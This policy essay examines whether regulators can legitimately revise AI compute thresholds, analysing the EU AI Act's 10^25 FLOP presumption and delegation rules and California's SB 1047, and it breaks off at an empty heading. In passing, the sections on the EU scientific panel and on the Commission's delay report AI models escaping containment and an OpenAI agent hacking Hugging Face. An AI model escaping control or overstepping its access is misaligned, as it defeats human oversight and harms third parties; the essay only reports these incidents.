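# Whether an AI regulator can be both flexible and legitimate: who sets the thresholds, and who answers for them

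## Why thresholds go out of date and why it matters who changes them

A threshold in law is a stated value above which a legal duty applies. Legislatures use thresholds in almost every field. The United States limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in its territory. Over the past few years, lawmakers have also started to write thresholds for artificial intelligence. They want to single out frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, without imposing paperwork on everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a rule for deciding who gets closer scrutiny, based on whether some quantity exceeds a fixed value.

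An AI threshold that a legislature chose with care can be wrong two years later, and legislatures rarely reopen a law that soon. They can let a government agency or an expert board change the threshold instead. Such bodies can act faster and usually understand the subject better, but voters did not elect them, and changing the threshold changes which companies must obey the law and how much danger the public has to live with. Central banks, medicines agencies and air-pollution regulators have worked under this tension for decades, while AI regulators are only beginning to.

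### Counting arithmetic to find danger

Most AI thresholds so far are based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. These calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), run on specialised chips and adjust the model's internal values until its predictions improve. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Biden used that figure in his 2023 executive order on AI, while the European Union chose 10^25, a tenth as much.

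Lawmakers use training compute to set thresholds because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors when developers train them with more compute, data and parameters. Smaller errors tend to bring more ability, and more ability means more ways to do harm. But these relationships are imprecise. Error falls smoothly as compute rises, while particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but larger versions could, starting at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions layered in this way tend to drift away from their purpose.

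Training compute is a crude measure, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests, is more directly related to the danger. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and good tests of a general-purpose system are hard to write. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute only as a first filter, to decide which developers have to report to the government and examine their models. They would use the results of those examinations to decide which safeguards to require. The largest companies already publish their own capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI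 and Google DeepMind each have a framework under which certain capabilities trigger stronger security.

### A fixed line, two years on

Suppose a legislature draws its line at 10^26 FLOP because it judges that models of that size deserve a closer look. Developers meanwhile keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same ability takes less compute every year. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

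compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. A developer could then match the model the legislature was worried about with 11 percent of the compute and have no obligations under the law.

Threefold a year is a reasonable figure and possibly a low one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on an estimate from 231 language models that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of around three- to fourfold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold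 a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes the refinement that follows the main training run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the highest rate, but it looked only at how much less compute later models need to reach an ability that an earlier model has already shown.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Compute that matches the 10^26 model after two years | Share of the line |
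|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 2.7-fold | Halving every 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 14% |
| 3-fold | Round figure | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1% |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.03% |

The lower rows should be read with some caution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold by direct observation, but individual cases ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. More fundamentally, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain comes from a few inventions that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a small developer would not get the full gain. A fixed threshold still goes out of date. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halves each year,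 a model that would have been at the threshold can be trained two years later with a quarter of that compute, which puts it below the threshold.

Growing training budgets have the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or twenty-five-fold every two years. Suppose a law set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. Two years later, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold would be only 4 percent of that. A firm that always trained with a tenth of the leader's compute would have gone from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law would now cover it even though it was no closer to the frontier.

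This has already happened at a lower threshold. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and more than forty released in 2023. The first model it recorded above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure depends heavily on investment, and the more extreme scenarios gave 61 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) separately forecast medians of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above the European threshold for the end of 2028.

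So a single threshold can be both too narrow and too broad. It misses the efficient model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and covers dozens of developers nowhere near the frontier. Something like the first error is visible in OpenAI's products. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Epoch AI thinks the "mini" models probably fall below even 10^25. Part of these models' strength comes from calculating for longer when a user asks a question, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

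Which of the two errors is worse depends on the threshold's purpose. Two years later, a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP is more capable than any the legislature first had in view. If the aim was to catch every model beyond a certain level of danger, the law is right to cover this one, and the threshold should fall to catch models that reach that level with less compute. If the aim was to watch the few models at the frontier, the threshold should rise. Published advice is split along the same lines. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about catastrophically dangerous models, concludes that a training threshold must fall as efficiency improves. Epoch AI, counting the models that a regulator would have to deal with, concluded that the threshold would need to rise unless the regulator could handle that many.

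Heim and Koessler give further reasons to move the threshold in either direction. A regulator could justify raising it if experience showed that models of a given size are harmless, or if society got better at defending itself, and could justify lowering it if attackers became more numerous or more determined. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance one fixed at a tenth of the largest training run to date. The regulator would not have to keep revising it, but would be committed in advance to following the frontier, and they would still want someone to have the power to correct it. An instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" therefore leaves open the main decision, which is how the threshold should move.

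### Statute or regulation

A legislature can define a covered model in a statute or let an agency define it in a regulation, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the tradeoff. An agency can usually write a more detailed rule and revise it sooner, because statutes face more votes and more opportunities for a veto, and legislators divide their attention among hundreds of subjects. A statute has the authorisation of elected representatives and is better protected in court, since a company can challenge a regulation, but not an act of Congress, on the ground that the agency exceeded its powers. This difference in protection has grown since 2024, when the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

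Regulations are faster to make than statutes, but they still take time. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Reaching the final text can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold during an eighteen-month rulemaking. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

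American export controls on supercomputers provide a precedent. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Raising the number was not enough, because the unit of measurement itself later stopped making sense, and for several years the controls did little.

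In many laws, the statute lays down a principle and the regulator sets the number. Biden's executive order had the same structure, though it was not a statute. It described the models of concern in general terms, such as those that would make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. It then directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the department did so. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, as any president can do with a predecessor's executive order. The EU's AI Act and a vetoed California bill that included a state expert board are attempts to establish this arrangement through legislation.

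It is hard to decide how much of a threshold the regulator should be allowed to change. If the statute lets it change only the number, it cannot respond when compute stops tracking capability, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to happen as developers rely more on other methods. If the regulator can also choose the measure, unelected officials decide which models to regulate, and the law becomes easier to challenge as an excessive grant of power. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies than models, for example based on their yearly spending on AI research. This would cover small but powerful models from large firms, but somebody would still have to set and revise the spending threshold.

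### What gives a regulator the right to move the line

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a body's power over those it binds. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of argument for it. Input-oriented arguments appeal to a decision's origin, which in a democracy means the participation of citizens or the people they elected. Output-oriented arguments appeal to the decision's results. An expert board that moves a compute threshold has little input legitimacy of its own, so it must rely heavily on results and has little other basis for its authority when they are bad. In a 2012 paper on the euro crisis, Scharpf described monetary union as a failure of output legitimacy.

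Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a stage between input and output called throughput, which covers how efficient, transparent and accountable the process is, and how open it is to consultation with the people it affects. A regulator changing a threshold would therefore publish its evidence, invite objections and explain the change. A secretive process can discredit a threshold even if it catches the dangerous models. Good procedure is still a poor substitute for input and output, and careful consultation will not make up for a threshold that misses those models.

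The amount of legitimacy a regulator needs also varies. Scharpf treats it as relative to the stakes, so a decision that affects people's vital interests or deepest convictions may need very strong arguments to justify it. A threshold that requires a company to file a report needs only modest authority, but one that requires it to stop training needs more.

Accountability is a narrower idea, the duty to explain decisions to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens divided it into three conditions: information about what the powerful party did, debate in which a competent body can demand a justification, and judgment, meaning that the body can impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies these conditions to six existing arrangements for governing AI. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation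 of AI medical devices highly because the agency reviews evidence before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw a product. These ratings are one analyst's, and they mostly concern whether regulators can hold developers to account. The same conditions also apply to regulators. When a regulator raises a threshold, a parliament or a court should be able to find out why, demand a justification and act if it is weak.

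*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as a sociological matter of whether the public in fact recognises a power as rightful. On that view, technical success does not confer authority. Social media companies greatly widened access to speech and still faced a revolt over who had given them the right to set its rules. Abiri argues that AI rules should be made through institutions that a society already accepts, with reasons people can follow and a real chance to contest the result. An expert board could meet these conditions, but its expertise would not by itself satisfy any of them.

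### The case for delegation and the case against

The best argument for letting an independent body set the threshold comes from Giandomenico Majone, the political scientist who traced the rise of the "regulatory state", in which independent expert bodies make rules that legislatures used to make. Part of the argument is that experts know more. Another part is that politicians face the next election, so their promises about the distant future are hard to believe. A government that has promised to keep a safety threshold will be tempted to raise it when a large employer is about to exceed it. A board with a fixed task and secure terms of office can keep the promise on the government's behalf, so companies and citizens can plan on that basis. Majone thought the argument suited policies that leave people in general better off, but that elected majorities should make the decisions that take from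 some people to give to others.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that delegation works because a legislature or electorate can monitor the body given the power, assess its performance and take the power back. Such oversight is harder in technical fields. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens admitting, during the Supreme Court's deliberations on an air-pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

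The most serious objection is that a threshold also fixes how much risk is acceptable, which expertise cannot settle. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but whether that risk is worth the benefits of cheaper and more widely available AI is a question of values, on which they have no special authority. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator may raise the threshold to relieve small firms as computing gets cheaper, but that in doing so "regulators accept a higher level of risk for society." This benefits the firms at the public's expense, and Majone reserved decisions about such transfers for elected majorities.

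Older industries have at least written down how much risk they accept, so people can dispute the figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative set of risk thresholds either, although governments made that a goal at their Seoul summit in 2024. Whoever sets a FLOP threshold is therefore also deciding how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

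The objection is strong, but it proves less than its supporters may want. Keeping the number in the statute does not keep the value judgment with the legislature, because the fixed line drifts and the level of accepted risk drifts with it, without anyone having voted for the change. Where the law is silent or obsolete, the companies' own thresholds are what remains, and their authors answer to shareholders. A more workable reading is that elected politicians should choose the goal, in terms definite enough to constrain whoever sets the number. How far that is possible for AI, where risk is so hard to measure, is uncertain. Other fields have tried it with varying success, and six questions bring out the differences between them:

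- Who chose the goal, and how precisely did they state it?
- Who set the number?
- How fast could the number move, and how fast did it move in practice?
- Who could overrule the decision, and did they ever do so?
- Who could dismiss the people who made it, and on what grounds?
- Did those people owe anyone their reasons?

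## The European Union's compute threshold for AI models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a compute threshold and a procedure for changing it. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, passed the law. They chose the goal and the initial threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to revise the threshold. Negotiators had agreed on the initial threshold in December 2023. Three years later, the Commission had published no sign of a revision, though governments and prominent scientists had asked for one.

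A model above the threshold normally counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Developers of other general-purpose models mostly have to supply documentation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

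### A presumption that can be corrected

The stricter duties are meant for models with "high-impact capabilities", which lawmakers defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official wording as of 27 July 2026), a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the presumption can be contested.

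The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer usually knows a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because developers plan such expensive runs in advance. The Commission would then learn about a model before anyone could test it.

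With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the provider fails to substantiate this, the Commission must reject the argument and the stricter duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The criteria cover the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. The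 provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

An outdated threshold therefore does less damage here than it would in a law that relied on the threshold alone. If it catches a harmless model, the provider can contest the classification. If it misses a small but powerful one, such as the "mini" models that Epoch AI thinks probably fall below 10^25, the Commission can designate it. But each correction is a separate decision about one company, and someone has to examine the evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. They will have less time to look for models the threshold misses if it wrongly covers many others.

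### What the Commission may change, and for how long

The Commission would change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule that amends or adds to non-essential parts of a law under powers granted by that law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date.

The Act also does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Lawmakers gave better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers pass it, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leaders. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those improve. Still, the Commission could defend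 a change in either direction, so the legislature has left it much of the choice between covering every dangerous model and covering only the few most advanced.

The European Commission's *Article 97* limits the power. It lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the term ends, or by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. Revocation doesn't cancel delegated acts already in force, so it would prevent further changes without restoring the old threshold.

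Parliament or the Council can also stop an individual act by objecting within three months of its adoption by the Commission, and either can extend that period by another three months. The act takes effect only when the period ends without an objection, or earlier if both say they won't object. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by about 24 percent during a three-month wait and 42 percent during a six-month one. That is tolerable for a threshold that people usually discuss in factors of ten. Drafting and consultation take additional time, but the procedure is still much quicker than passing a new law.

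### Why the scientists can only advise

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, but EU law makes it very difficult to let the panel set a technical threshold. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to delegate this kind of rule-making to the Commission and names no other recipient. It also restricts the delegation to "non-essential elements" of a law. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cites the settled case law behind this restriction, under which only the legislature may make the rules central to a law's subject.

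In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that a rule is essential if making it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as how to weigh conflicting interests. The compute threshold is hard to classify under this test. The Act treats it as a technical detail, but it determines which companies carry the heaviest duties and how much risk the public accepts. A modest revision is probably safe in court, since the legislature asked for revisions and defined their purpose. A threshold so high that hardly any model exceeded it would be easier to challenge, because the Commission would in effect have repealed part of the law. The courts cannot rule on a revision until the Commission adopts a delegated act that someone can challenge.

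A separate line of cases concerns agencies. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two bodies in Brussels run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal, and the Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged the payments they demanded. The Court ruled in 1958 that an institution may hand over clearly defined executive powers, subject to its supervision, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The ruling for decades discouraged the creation of strong European agencies.

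The Court relaxed the rule somewhat in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, when financial stability is under threat. The judges upheld the power because the legislature had specified when ESMA could use it and what and whom it had to consider and consult, and because courts could review its decisions. An EU agency for AI could perhaps adjust a compute threshold on similar terms, but the more exactly the law specified those terms, the less the agency's experts could decide. American law gives a legislature more room to leave such a threshold to an agency.

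The scientific panel is a group of advisers, not an agency, and has no power to make rules. The Commission set out how it works in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. While serving, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation doesn't list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal. However, the Commission decides whom to reappoint after two years, so members have less protection than a long fixed term would give them.

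The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. Issuing one requires a majority of the members, or at least 31 on a full panel. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons when it refuses to request information from a company, but not when it closes an alert. This leaves a gap under Bovens's conditions for accountability, because the panel can raise a concern and never learn why the AI Office did not act on it.

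The European Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties had begun to apply. It lists 60 members, most of them academics, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Their official tasks include advising on how to classify models. So far, though, they have given much of their attention to incidents in which companies lost control of models. The panel held a special meeting about these incidents on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say when models had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks,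 manipulation, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Commission's account of that meeting doesn't mention the compute threshold.

The EU could give the panel of independent scientists more influence over the threshold without changing the treaty. In financial regulation, ESMA drafts many technical standards and the Commission adopts them, explaining any changes it makes. The AI Act could have required the panel to recommend a threshold and the Commission to respond publicly. Instead, Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts designated by each member state before it adopts a delegated act, including one that changes the threshold. It does not require the Commission to consult the panel.

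### Two years of requests to raise the number

Few people minded the threshold when the Act was new. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that a handful of companies made models with systemic risk and that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, those of late 2026 would use about 125 times as much compute as those of late 2023. If training efficiency also tripled each year over that period, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold no longer singled out the most advanced models, and it was too high to catch every model as capable as those it first covered.

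The political pressure all concerned the first problem. In January 2025, France asked the Commission for an urgent review, to be finished by the time the duties started in August, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a German proposal to completely revise the criteria for systemic risk and delay other parts of the Act by a year. Lobbyists made a similar case. One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, called for a higher threshold because the existing one risked being "too blunt".

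Relief for national companies is a weak reason to change a safety rule, and Majone thought an independent body could resist that kind of temptation. But people with no such interest also wanted a revision. Bertuzzi named Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI and now a member of the scientific panel, among the experts who supported both a revision and a way for companies to rebut the classification.

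The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Rules written for the richest laboratories would then apply to companies with far smaller safety teams. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised the statement as a call for a higher threshold, but the drafters wrote only of "updating" it. They also suggested a fast procedure for contesting the presumption, thresholds that take account of capability, and published enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

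The last of these is the easiest for the Commission but the hardest to reconcile with the Act's checks. If the Commission announced that it would not pursue models well behind the frontier, it would in practice raise the threshold without a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would not have three months to object. The companies would also have less certainty, since an enforcement priority is easier to reverse than a legal threshold.

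The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note seen by MLex, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, with work on the criteria for systemic risk ranked lower. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although analysts expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

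Parliament and the Council had an opportunity to change the threshold in 2026, when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's duties and changed many of its articles. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages the omnibus amended. Article 51 has no such mark, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission's report on the panel's November meeting mentions first enforcement actions, but neither a new threshold nor the designation of a model below the existing one. Parliament or the Council could normally still have objected in early December to a delegated act adopted since early September, so the original threshold was almost certainly still in force.

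There are respectable reasons for waiting. Enforcement had only just begun, and a regulator that has never examined a model under the new rules knows little about which ones deserve examination. It was also not an obvious time to reduce the number of companies under scrutiny. Stan notes that the Commission's powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. But the Commission has not publicly given reasons like these for its inaction, and an unexplained delay is hard to question.

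### A review twice a year

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre contains the most developed proposal for keeping the threshold current. The four were outside experts, including Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the Heim and Koessler paper, and the Commission doesn't necessarily share their views. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to follow a fixed level of capability over time, which efficiency gains make increasingly difficult. They recommend 10^26 FLOP for this purpose, and write that the existing threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

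After that, the regulator would hold a review with technical experts twice a year, and could call an extra one if something important changed. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers and how much recent models' capabilities and training methods have improved. The regulator would also have to weigh the cost to companies and its own capacity. The authors acknowledge that these considerations conflict, since better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold and a shortage of staff is a reason to raise it. They ask the enforcers to say how many models they can realistically evaluate, because the right threshold depends partly on that number.

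This means that the staffing of a public office helps determine how much risk the public accepts. The concern is legitimate, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can examine the models above it. But if a regulator may always raise the threshold when it is overstretched, a government that dislikes the rules can weaken them by cutting the regulator's budget. The code's drafters instead recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

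Forecasts suggest that raising the threshold to 10^26 once would not be enough for long. Kumar and Manning give ranges as well as the median figures for the end of 2028 cited in the previous section. They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run.

| Threshold | Models covered, median forecast |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 165 in total by the end of 2028 (90% range: 103 to 306) |
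| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 81 in total by the end of 2028 (90% range: 45 to 148) |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The last row counts new models each year and the others count all models to date, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, only the moving threshold comes close to the target of 10 to 20. Erben and colleagues list it as an option to combine with the regular reviews. They suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in frontier training, which would be steadier than tying it to the single largest run.

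A steadier measure than the record training run would be wise. If one company trained a model with twenty times as much compute as anyone else, a threshold at a tenth of the record would release every competitor from the presumption, though their models would be no less dangerous. The regulator would also have to know the size of the record run, which companies often don't disclose. With two reviews a year and an objection period of up to six months, the next review could begin before the previous change had taken effect. A formula adopted once, with the power to override it, would avoid this overlap, but Parliament and the Council would then be approving future thresholds they had not seen.

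The proposal also depends on the second route into the rules, designation by the Commission. Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. If the threshold rises to 10^26, designation has to cover a much wider range of models, including efficient ones that match the frontier models of a year or two earlier. Unless the Commission designates the dangerous ones in practice, raising the threshold would only reduce oversight.

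### How often Parliament and the Council object

If the Commission does set a new threshold, the change will go to Parliament and the Council, which have stopped only a small number of delegated acts. The Commission has adopted well over a thousand since the Lisbon Treaty, which created them, took effect in December 2009.

Objections may be rare because the threat of one deters the Commission from adopting rules that would be rejected. In September 2016 Parliament rejected technical rules on the information sheets that come with certain investment products by 602 votes to 4, because members thought the sheets would mislead savers. The Commission had to rewrite the rules, and the law behind them started a year late. In March 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories.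 Member governments complained that the Commission had drawn up the list without a transparent process, and the Commission later published a new method. Such rejections give officials good reason to find out what members and governments will accept before they adopt anything.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone reads the acts. Most are long and technical, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The rules also make objecting difficult. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend an act; they can only accept or reject it as a whole.

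The figures alone can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how many people studied an act that passed without objection. A contested case from July 2022 is more informative. After months of public argument, Parliament voted on whether to reject rules that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable. Rejection needed 353 votes, but only 278 members voted for it and 328 voted against, so the rules passed despite the scrutiny. The check probably works where money or publicity draws attention to a rule, and is probably close to a formality elsewhere.

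The compute threshold is in the first group. France, Germany and the companies have followed it for two years, and some members of Parliament would probably resist a large increase. A low rate of objections across all subjects is therefore poor evidence that this act would pass unexamined.

A more serious limitation is that the check applies only when the Commission acts. Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold, but they can't use an objection to obtain one. They could write a new number into the Act themselves, as they could have done in the omnibus, but that would require the slow procedure that delegation was meant to avoid. They or a member government could also go to court. Sweden did so when the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law.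 But that law set a deadline, whereas Article 51 requires a new threshold only "when necessary". A government that sued would first have to persuade the judges that a new threshold was necessary, and the Act leaves that assessment largely to the Commission.

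## California's rejected board for frontier models

In the EU, independent scientists advise on AI models and the Commission decides. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have given experts more power than that. A state agency would have reset a compute threshold every year, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each new figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which leaves the threshold to the legislature.

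Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers of a "covered model" would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties were heavy, so much of the argument was about which models the bill covered, and legislators rewrote that definition several times in one summer.

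### A threshold that moved by itself

Until June 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute that it should score at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much "in 2024". The bill's June version shows the second test as deleted.

The test would have adjusted automatically as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have matched one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and come under the law. This depended on the words "in 2024", which fixed the level of capability. Without them, developers would have compared their models with one trained on 10^26 FLOP by current methods, and the threshold would have stayed near 10^26. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047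 (Wiener)* (2024), the words were a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to delete. They were still in the bill when the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

The test left developers uncertain whether a model would be covered, because they had to predict its performance before training and had no official figure to compare it with. Critics also feared that the test would gradually bring in small developers with modest models. In June Wiener dropped the test. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for rented computing. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that supporters of regulation thought the change weakened the bill and would shorten its useful life.

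### A regulator and a board to supervise it

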